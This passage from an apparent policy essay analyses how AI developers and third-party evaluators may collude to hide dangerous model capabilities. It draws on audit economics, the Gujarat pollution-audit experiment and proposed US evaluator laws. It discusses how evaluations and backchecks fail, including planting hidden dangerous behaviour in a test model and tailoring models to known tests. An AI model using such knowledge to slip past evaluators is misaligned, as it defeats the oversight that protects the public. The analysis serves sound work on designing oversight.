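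These arrangements assume that the principal carries out the audits it promised. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) drop that assumption, as the inspection game does, and find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

The 1993 model assumes that external auditors are honest. In the prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée instead assume that every auditor can be bribed, and they have the principal send two at once. If the auditors' reports differ, the principal punishes the one who lied and rewards the one who told the truth. With $100 million at stake, the developer can offer each auditor at most $50 million. If the penalty and the reward are both above $50 million, each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

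The scheme fails if the two auditors can coordinate, and AI evaluators know each other well. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, investigated the Hugging Face breach together. Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that both auditors always see the truth and can prove it. But two honest AI evaluators may get different results from the same model, so a principal who punished every disagreement would encourage them to copy each other.

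Sending two auditors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also consider sending the second only sometimes. For this to prevent collusion, the principal must sometimes tell the second auditor that it is second, without letting the agent know. An auditor who knows the first one took a bribe can collect a reward for exposing it, so it demands a larger bribe than the agent can afford.

### Payment without a bribe

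No case of a developer bribing an AI evaluator is publicly known. A cash bribe would be an unreliable way to buy silence because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, an inspector who has taken the money can still threaten to report the offence and ask for more. The parties can avoid this by agreeing that the inspector will give the evidence to the offender or never collect it. That could be easy in AI, where an evaluator may run its tests on the developer's own computers and leave the only logs there.

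Tirole thought most secret rewards inside organizations take forms other than money. He cited as evidence Michel Crozier's studies of French public bodies, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own workshops. Tirole argued that long relationships make such alliances easier to sustain, and that this helps explain why organizations use consultants and move civil servants around.

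Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, models an auditor that hides bad news without any agreement with the manager. The auditor earns more from the client than it could elsewhere and wants to be rehired, so a credible threat of dismissal is enough to keep it silent. The threat would not be credible if shareholders took every dismissal as a sign of bad news, because the manager would then not dare to fire an honest auditor. Collusion is therefore easier when the auditor also does other work for the company, which gives the manager more innocent reasons to end the relationship.

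An AI developer can have many innocent reasons for not inviting an evaluator back, such as a tight launch schedule or a next model that is too sensitive. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the evaluator's last report influenced the decision.

An evaluator may fear losing benefits other than a fee. METR, for example, worried about future invitations after the Hugging Face investigation. Being the first to test a famous model also brings publicity, which helps an evaluator attract donors and staff. An individual tester may hope to work for the developer one day at a much higher salary. A developer can offer any of these benefits without breaking the law, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they were given in exchange for a particular omission.

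The collusion condition can include these losses by making R negative, because the evaluator now loses by being honest. In the original example, a true report costs the developer $100 million and the expected penalties for lying are $120 million. Suppose $96 million of those penalties fall on the developer and $24 million on the evaluator. If a true report would also cost the evaluator future work worth $30 million to it, then R is −$30 million and the right-hand side of the condition falls to $90 million. The developer gains $4 million from silence and the evaluator gains $6 million, without any side payment. The developer would have paid someone for that future work anyway, so using it to reward silence costs nothing extra.

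How the law divides the penalty matters again when the payment is tacit. If the evaluator's share of the expected penalty were $40 million, future work worth $30 million would not buy its silence, and the developer would have to add a cash bribe. A law that fines only developers therefore leaves a gap that it would not leave if all collusion involved cash.

Acemoglu's theory also gives a reason to prefer penalties to bonuses. A bonus for reporting bad news works well in a single audit with a cash bribe on offer, but in a long relationship, bonuses make the auditor's position more valuable, so the auditor has more to lose by being dismissed. A flat fee combined with the threat of a lawsuit avoids this problem, and Acemoglu notes that shareholders usually control auditors this way.

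### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

An evaluator caught lying may never be believed again, which would leave it with little to sell. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have long defended themselves with this argument. They are a useful comparison because the companies whose debt they rate usually pay them.

In the collusion condition, a lost reputation is part of the evaluator's penalty, so it too is multiplied by q. The threat of losing it deters lying only if someone is likely to find out, and only if the lost future income is worth more than the client. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model the second requirement in *Rating the raters* and find that reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, an agency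 with a good enough reputation will inflate its ratings.

The value of a good reputation also changes with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, predict that ratings become less accurate in a boom. Agencies have more to gain in the short term because fees are high, their mistakes take longer to show because defaults are rare, and they struggle to keep good analysts.

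The subprime crisis fits these predictions. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. That figure alone doesn't prove collusion, since an honest agency could also have failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

A study by Griffin and Tang comes closer to separating pressure from error. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes it alongside its own experiment, which found that pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, routinely reported false readings for the plants that paid them. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap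 between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than its ratings conveyed, although the monitoring team may simply have had better methods.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The investor-paid agency might have biases of its own, but it is hard to see why those would grow with its rival's income from a client. This is fairly good evidence that reputation does not fully offset the incentive to win repeat business, even for firms that depend on their reputations.

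Concern for reputation probably deters AI evaluators from false reporting less than it deters rating agencies. Bond defaults are public, and anyone can look up the rating a bond had, but a dangerous ability that an evaluator hid may never cause visible harm. AI evaluators also keep testing for new kinds of danger, where they have no track record that a bad report could damage.

Some evaluators have an advantage that the agencies lacked. If METR's donors want honest assessments, a false one would endanger its main source of money. This is close to the case where Mathis and colleagues expect reputation to deter false reports. A contractor with one or two large clients is much more exposed to pressure from them. Developers choose their evaluators and may prefer discreet ones, so the contractor may also want a reputation for discretion. Similarly, Polinsky and Shavell argue that corrupt inspectors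 have a reason to keep their side of a bargain, so that others will bribe them in future.

An evaluator can protect its reputation only if it is also free to disagree in public. If Anthropic refused to let SecureBio publish its review of the August risk report, readers could not tell whether SecureBio had objected, and SecureBio's reputation would suffer or benefit from a rating it might not believe.

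## Choosing, paying and checking evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to stay silent even without a bribe. One remedy is to stop the developer from choosing and paying the evaluator. Economists tested this on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment large enough to measure how much more honest the auditors became.

### The Gujarat experiment

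Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court introduced the scheme because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The board gave audits only a cursory look because it believed they were inaccurate, even though its rules looked strict. It recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate and have its reports for other clients declared void. Plants that broke the pollution limits risked fines or closure, and in the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about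 10% of the plants in the study.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules, which required each plant to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then tested the auditors' honesty with backchecks, which repeated a random 20% of their readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

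In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants to find out how much auditors lied under the old rules. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants cutting their pollution only as far as the law required can't explain the auditors' cluster just below the limit, because the colleges would have found the same cluster.

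The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors cannot explain this, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Some lying probably continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new rules were still in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. That is a large drop in a place this polluted. For one common measure of water pollution, even 0.13 standard deviations equalled 89% of the legal limit. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70%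 of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Penalties that already existed

The experiment used backchecks to raise q, without raising any legal penalty. F was already large because an auditor could lose its whole business for a false report, but q had been close to zero because nobody repeated the measurements. Random assignment and flat pay also removed most of what an auditor could gain by pleasing the plant, which made the collusion condition harder to satisfy. Doubling Gujarat's penalties alone would probably have achieved very little.

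It is much harder to tell which part of the package made reports more accurate, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately and introduced them together. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. But every auditor at these plants became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison. Backchecks may have helped too, since audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent backcheck there, presumably because they realised that they could be checked again.

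There are also good theoretical reasons to think each part needs the others. A randomly assigned auditor on a flat wage can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. An auditor that faces backchecks can still profit from a reputation for leniency if it needs plants to hire it. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, even an independent auditor may skip them.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers could start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

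### Repeating a test on an AI model

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment. Evaluators of AI models can rarely repeat each other's work that closely. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many evaluations depend on private prompts or on the skill of particular experts, and small differences in settings or timing can change the results substantially. A developer may also have updated the model before a second team tests it.

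Even a perfectly organised repeat evaluation might not settle who was right. A second pollution reading is informative whether it is higher or lower than the first, but a search for a dangerous ability sets only a lower limit on the danger. If the second team finds the ability, the first team may still have missed it honestly. Both teams may have missed it if the second finds nothing.

Suppose a competent team finds a dangerous ability half the time. Over 20 models with that ability, an honest evaluator would miss it in 10, while a corrupt one would report finding nothing in all 20. The regulator backchecks a fifth of each evaluator's negative reports, and the backcheckers also find the ability half the time. On average, they would contradict the honest evaluator once and the corrupt one twice. No regulator could fairly punish anyone on that evidence. The Gujarat researchers could compare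 more than 13,000 audit readings, whereas an AI evaluator may test only a few major models a year.

Backchecks can still catch some misreporting in AI evaluations. If an evaluator ran a fixed benchmark, a second team can rerun it on a stored copy of the model, which should expose a fabricated score. If the evaluator kept complete logs, the second team can search them for alarming results left out of the report. Neither check would reveal that the evaluator had deliberately chosen a weak test.

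A regulator could use planted flaws to check evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A regulator could send an evaluator a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that the regulator knows about. An evaluator that repeatedly failed to report such behaviour would be either careless or dishonest, and the regulator should stop relying on it. However, the regulator would probably need a developer's help to make the model, and the developer could warn the evaluator.

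Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the engineering colleges that checked them never competed with them for clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that dedicated evaluators of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people in total. A lottery among them might send cybersecurity specialists to test for biological risks, and any backchecker would probably know the people it was checking. The regulator could instead assign evaluators at random within each specialty and keep each assignment for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as seems likely with an AI developer.

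### Paying for vigilance

The bonus in Gujarat rewarded accuracy, whether the news was good or bad. A government that can't measure accuracy may prefer to pay evaluators for each violation they catch, which costs nothing when they catch none. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why this can fail.

The model describes a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators to enforce them. Every AI company must use one of these regulators, which are evaluators that can slow down a company they catch behaving unsafely. A regulator can buy good tools, which cost 1 unit and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or it can save the money and catch none. Companies see which option the regulator chose before they decide whether to cut corners.

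In the most important case, good tools are enough to make developers behave safely. The table shows what a private regulator earns in this case if the government offers it 1.2 units.

| | Government pays only for catches | Government pays unless the regulator misses something |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools, so developers behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor tools, so developers cut corners | 0 | 0 |

The government could pay a regulator only for the violations it catches, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. A regulator with good tools deters every violation, so it earns nothing, loses what it spent on the tools, and would do better to buy none. The same problem arises in the inspection game, where an inspector who values only catches loses interest once everyone is honest.

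Under the recommended vigilant incentive, the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A regulator with good tools then keeps its payment of 1.2 units and makes a small profit. One with poor tools loses the payment because it fails to notice developers cutting corners.

This is compatible with Tirole's argument that a large reward for reporting a bad result can prevent collusion, because the two payments solve different problems. A reward for bad results gives an evaluator a reason to report what it has found, but no reason to keep looking when there is little to find. Bounties can also tempt evaluators to exaggerate. Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system could have the same effect if it gave the highest marks to those who reported the most violations. The press already gives AI evaluators some of this incentive, because it takes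 more interest in a broken safeguard than in a sound one.

Even in the model, vigilant incentives sometimes fail. If developers behave safely whatever the regulator does, poor tools earn the regulator the same payment as good ones and cost less. In the simulations, regulators sometimes became complacent for this reason, and unsafe behaviour returned. If developers behave unsafely whatever the regulator does, a regulator with good tools keeps only 36% of the payment on average, or about 0.43 units, which doesn't cover the cost of the tools. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it limits regulation when the risks are low and society would rather have the technology sooner. But they find that larger payments are justified when an accident would seriously harm people outside the company.

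The biggest practical problem is that the government has to discover what the regulator missed. In the model, it always does. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a regulator with poor tools keeps its payment the rest of the time, and it does better with good tools only if the payment exceeds 1/m units. With m at 20%, the government would have to pay more than 5 units instead of just over 1. A low chance of detection therefore makes it expensive to keep evaluators careful, as well as to keep developers honest.

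### Who should check the evaluators?

Until 2002, American accountants mostly reviewed each other's work. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares idealised versions of the two systems.

In one model, an auditor decides how hard to examine a project that may be bad. If the auditor passes the project, a reviewer can spend resources to find out whether it is bad, and the auditor suffers a loss if it turns out to be. A peer reviewer has some expert knowledge of whether the audit went wrong, but decides how much to check only after seeing the report. A public inspector lacks that knowledge, but commits in advance to a level of checking that the auditor knows.

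The equations show roughly how much each advantage is worth. The table uses invented values in which the auditor's loss is 80% of the number that sets the cost of its effort, and the investors' loss from a bad project is 80% of the number that sets the cost of checking.

| Reviewer | Chance that the reviewer exposes a bad project the auditor passed | Chance that the auditor catches a bad project |
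|---|---|---|
| No expert knowledge and no commitment | 37% | 15% |
| Commitment only | 48% | 19% |
| Perfect knowledge only | 80% | 32% |

A perfectly informed peer reviewer does best because it skips the good audits and concentrates on the bad ones. Real peer reviewers know much less. Gao and colleagues prove that investors are better off with peer review only if the reviewer is well enough informed, and that expensive checks favour the committed inspector.

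They also find that a larger penalty for the auditor makes a peer reviewer check less, because the reviewer expects more careful audits. The auditor still works harder overall, unlike in the simplest inspection game, where a larger penalty doesn't change the inspected party's behavior. But an inspector who has committed to a level of checking can't cut back, so the same penalty has more effect. A government that raises the penalties for evaluators should therefore also set in advance how often they are checked.

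The model probably overstates the benefits of peer review, because it assumes that the reviewer acts for investors. In practice, a reviewer may be lenient with a peer that will review the reviewer's own work next year. This is a serious risk among AI evaluators, who are few and often work together. But they also have much of the expertise, and a public inspector without it might check often and learn little. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a system can combine peer reviewers' expertise with a public inspector's ability to commit to a rate of checking. An inspector that made this commitment and hired experienced evaluators to do the checking would probably work better than either pure system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body, a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

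### Designs for AI

Current proposals differ mostly in who controls the evaluator. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though details vary.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who rechecks its work? | Who can dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The licensing agency | The agency, by revoking the licence, and probably the developer, by hiring another |
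| Assigned evaluators | A public body, preferably by lot | A levy or public fund | Separate backcheckers | The public body |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Nobody, unless the law provides for it | The government |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer | The insurer, though the developer may be able to change insurers |
| AI Assurance Levels | Open at lower levels, with independently selected teams at the highest | Anyone at lower levels, but not the developer at the third | An oversight body from the third level | An accrediting body |

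### Licensed verifiers

The leading federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to hire independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the government licenses. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan but detailed commentary, puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

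The verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately limit catastrophic risk. This goes further than California's SB 53, which lets the company decide how much to promise, because a vague framework could fail the review. The bill's penalties are also heavier than SB 53's, with a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

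According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan's office said the legislation would also bring the subject matter of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If so, the audits due to start in Illinois in 2028 might never take place in their present form.

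AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot, enacted by Connecticut in spring 2026, that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which would have offered developers protection from lawsuits, failed this session, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

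The best argument for licensed verifiers is that they can keep up with the technology. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has done most to promote the idea, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, while a testing method written into law would soon be out of date. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. The government also wouldn't need to employ hundreds of specialists, and a verifier that did bad work could lose its licence, which might put a specialised firm out of business.

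But Gujarat's auditors already competed for work and held licences that the board could revoke if they lied. Competition made them cheaper and more lenient because the plants chose them. AI Frontiers makes the same objection to the current proposals, under which developers would typically select and pay their verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against this. According to Amuse on X, it has rules on conflicts of interest and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the market for verifiers every year, including their independence. Such a review could reveal that developers were seeking out lenient verifiers, but it would not test whether a particular report was true. The June draft also included a liability shield for verifiers, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. A shield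 might attract more firms into the market, but it would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which Acemoglu thought a better way to control auditors than bonuses.

The arguments for competing verifiers don't depend on developers choosing their own. Congress could keep the licences and make developers pay for verification, but have the licensing agency assign each verifier and repeat some of the verifier's tests. Verifiers would then have to compete for the agency's good opinion.

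### Assigned evaluators

The best evidence supports having a public body assign and pay evaluators, as this worked in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several possible funding sources, including an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. It recommends none of them, because so little evidence exists on how they compare.

Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. The paper estimates that a basic audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating one in five audits in full would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

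Removing the fee doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but critics still dispute its independence. The public body that assigns evaluators also becomes a target for influence, which is a good reason to assign them by lottery. An official who wanted to help a developer then couldn't choose the most lenient evaluator for it, but might still decide which evaluators are in the lottery.

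### Government testing

A government laboratory has less reason to soften its findings than a firm that needs repeat business. It may also have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a serious team. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. According to Amuse on X, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough.

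In the model of Bova and colleagues, a government that regulates companies directly deters more unsafe behaviour than private regulators do, but it also slows harmless projects. The comparison assumes that the government detects violations as well as the best private regulators and never loses interest. Neither assumption is safe. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because it thought the government's inspectors were failing.

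Government testing also puts a lot of trust in one organisation, because the same government hires the testers, pays them and decides what the public may read. When American officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports, no other body had a duty to publish the results. A law could reduce this risk by giving another agency, or the legislature's own auditors, the right to repeat some of the tests.

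### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to hire a good evaluator and want accurate findings. This is an advantage over a verifier that earns its fee whether or not the model later causes harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes insurers as natural principals for auditors, because they profit from measuring risk accurately.

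The insurer's incentive is weakest for the largest disasters because the policy caps its losses, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. Suppose a $5 million investigation would remove a 0.1% chance of a $20 billion accident. The investigation is worth $20 million to the public. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the investigation saves the insurer only $1 million on average, so the insurer won't order it.

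Insurers normally learn about risk from past claims, and there have been none for catastrophic AI accidents. Some insurers might compete for developers' business by asking fewer questions, at least until the first large claim. An insurer can also protect itself by charging a higher premium and telling nobody why. A regulator that relied on insurance would need the right to see the evaluator's findings, because otherwise a dangerous result could raise a developer's premium without reaching the public.

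### How deeply an evaluator looks

An independent evaluator can report only what it can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers, some internal documents and the company's word | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
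| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, decision records, and interviews across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and relevant decisions | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

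The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable, projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and gave 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and AAL-4 if companies and governments invested enough.

An AAL-2 audit should deter misreports much better than an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company tells it at face value, so it can find honest mistakes but will probably miss a lie. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and can catch a developer that published only the favourable ones. Suppose a misreport worth $100 million to the company has a 5% chance of detection at AAL-1 and a 30% chance at AAL-2 (these odds are invented). The fine needed to deter it falls from $2 billion to about $333 million. The better audit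 may cost only several hundred thousand dollars more, so requiring one would be far easier for a legislature than collecting a $2 billion fine.

Deeper audits also take longer to develop, and this proposal applies its strictest independence rules only to them. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the developer may pay the auditor at any level below AAL-3. Strict independence rules need not wait for deeper audits. The audits in Gujarat were shallow but still became much more honest under the new rules.

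## Penalties that discourage testing and disclosure

An auditor who repeats a developer's tests can catch a false result, but if the developer never ran the test, there is nothing to repeat. A developer has at least four options: it can test a model and disclose the result, test it and lie about a bad result, test it and withhold a bad result, or not run the test. So far we have mostly considered the first two. A heavy penalty for false statements makes lying less attractive without making disclosure more attractive, so a developer that stops lying may withhold the result or skip the test instead.

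### Four choices

Suppose a test costs $2 million and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it would reveal a dangerous ability. Launching on time with a reassuring result is worth $100 million, and disclosing a bad result delays the launch and loses all of that. Launching without publishing any result for this danger is worth $90 million, because some customers are wary. Investigators would prove that the developer lied about a bad result 20% of the time, but would prove that it hid one only 5% of the time. The fine is the same for both, and there is no fine for not testing. The table shows what each option is worth to the developer on average, in millions of dollars.

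| Option | Fine of $10 million | Fine of $100 million | Fine of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and disclose any result | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Test and lie about a bad result | **97** | 88 | 38 |
| Test and stay silent about a bad result | 92.8 | **90.5** | 78 |
| Don't test | 90 | 90 | **90** |

The developer lies if the fine is $10 million, stays silent if it is $100 million, and doesn't test if it is $600 million. The largest fine makes lying less profitable than disclosure, as the legislature intended, but the developer avoids both by not testing. The public may be worse off than with the $10 million fine, because a developer that lies knows about the danger and can quietly guard against it.

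American housing law creates a similar incentive. Sellers and landlords of most homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about, but federal law doesn't require them to test for it. Owners who never test can truthfully say they don't know of any lead, and they avoid the risk of finding some and having to tell every later buyer.

Customers could punish silence by assuming the worst. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this can force sellers to reveal everything, since even a seller with a mediocre product wants to show that it isn't terrible. But this works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. If some developers haven't tested, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one of them. In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found that compulsory disclosure can discourage sellers from testing at all,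 because they would have to publish any bad result.

The good-faith exemption in the American state laws gives developers another reason not to test. A developer that avoided a test can perhaps sincerely call its model safe, which it couldn't do after seeing a bad result. The exemption also requires the statement to be reasonable, and a judge might well find it unreasonable to vouch for an untested model. A developer can avoid that risk by not mentioning the danger. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but prosecutors must usually show that the person thought the fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That is difficult when a manager simply didn't order a test.

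Making results impossible to fake doesn't stop people from hiding them. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) models a scientist who may privately discover that a project is promising. The scientist can hide this finding to keep earning higher bonuses, and Li shows that making findings verifiable does not by itself benefit the employer. When the private finding is bad news, Li identifies conditions under which the employer stops the project and the scientist has no reason to misreport. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for an AI developer, which may earn as much from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

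The example leaves out some good reasons to test. A developer would suffer badly if its model caused a disaster, and its staff may insist on knowing the risks. Developers also sometimes publish results that hurt them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on it.

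### What a duty to test changes

A legislature can require certain tests and fine developers that skip them. A missing test is much easier to prove than a lie, because the regulator can ask for the result and the developer will have nothing to hand over. In the example, a fine of just over $42 million, imposed every time a developer skips the test, would make skipping it worse for the developer than disclosing the result.

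The developer could still test and stay silent, which is worth $78 million even with the largest fine. So the law must also require developers to report the result of every compulsory test, which makes a missing report as obvious as a missing test. The developer then has to either lie or disclose, and with a $600 million fine it does better to disclose.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and regularly send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. But the word "any" leaves open how much assessment a company must do. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, companies have a reason to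 skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

Even a strict duty cannot guarantee that a developer tries hard to find problems. If the developer in the example picks a weak test that detects the dangerous ability only one time in ten, it will see a bad result 5% of the time instead of 50%, and reporting honestly will be worth $93 million on average instead of $48 million. Nine in ten dangerous models would pass, even though every published report would be true.

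The regulator could specify the tests, but a developer can prepare a model for a test it knows in advance, and a list of required tests can't cover dangers no one has thought of. The Hugging Face intrusion began during an evaluation of hacking ability, and the most alarming thing it revealed was something the evaluation was not designed to measure.

### A smaller fine for those who confess

A regulator can encourage companies to confess by reducing the fine for confession instead of raising the expected penalty for silence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, so a company that breaks the rule and stays silent expects to pay 20. If the regulator offers a fine of 19 to any company that confesses before an investigation, a guilty company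 does better to confess. Breaking the rule is barely more attractive than before because it still costs 19.

The regulator saves money because it needn't investigate companies that confess. If 30 of 100 companies have broken the rule and each check costs $1 million, checking a fifth of the 100 costs $20 million. Once the 30 confess, checking a fifth of the remaining 70 costs $14 million. Cautious companies also gain, because they pay a small fine for certain instead of facing a small chance of a large one. Early confession can also limit the damage, for instance after a toxic spill.

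The right discount for confessing depends on how likely the regulator was to find out anyway. Suppose the full fine is 100. If the chance of detection is 5%, the fine for confessing has to be just under 5, but if investigators already have enough evidence to make conviction 90% likely, it can be just under 90. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small to persuade people to come forward.

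If every guilty company confesses under this scheme, the rest are innocent, yet the regulator must keep checking a fifth of them to keep the threat credible. As in the inspection game, a regulator that hasn't committed to regular checks would soon stop, and companies would then have no reason to confess.

Self-reporting also saves little if the regulator has to watch everyone anyway. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, police posted at a roadside must be there for the other drivers even if one driver admits to speeding. An evaluator stationed inside an AI company is in much the same position.

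Some of their explanations for why people don't confess fit AI well. Companies may underestimate the odds of detection, or know their own case is unusually hard to detect. They may also not know they have done anything wrong, which is quite possible for a developer running hundreds of thousands of automated tests. A discount for confessing won't lead such a company to come forward unless it has some reason to look for violations.

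### When publicity costs more than the fine

Confession can also cost a company its reputation, a launch or a series of lawsuits. Let L be that loss, and assume for now that it is the same whether the company confesses or someone exposes it. With a reduced fine r, confession costs r + L for certain, while silence costs q(F + L) on average. An honest regulator can therefore persuade the company to confess only if

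r < qF − (1 − q)L.

With F = 100 and q = 20%, a loss of 10 means the fine for confessing must be below 12 instead of 20. At a loss of 25, the company is no better off confessing even if the regulator waives the fine. At larger losses, the regulator would have to pay companies to confess. For an AI developer, a delayed launch could easily cost far more than any fine in current state laws, so a discount on the fine alone would achieve almost nothing.

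Better detection encourages disclosure by raising both the expected fine for concealment and the chance that the bad publicity will come anyway. With a reputational loss of 25 and a detection probability of 50%, a company does better to confess if the fine for confessing is below 37.5. Disclosure also becomes more attractive if the public judges a cover-up more harshly than a confession. If the reputational loss is 75 for an exposed cover-up and only 25 for a confession, confessing is the better choice with a fine below 10, even when the detection probability is 20%.

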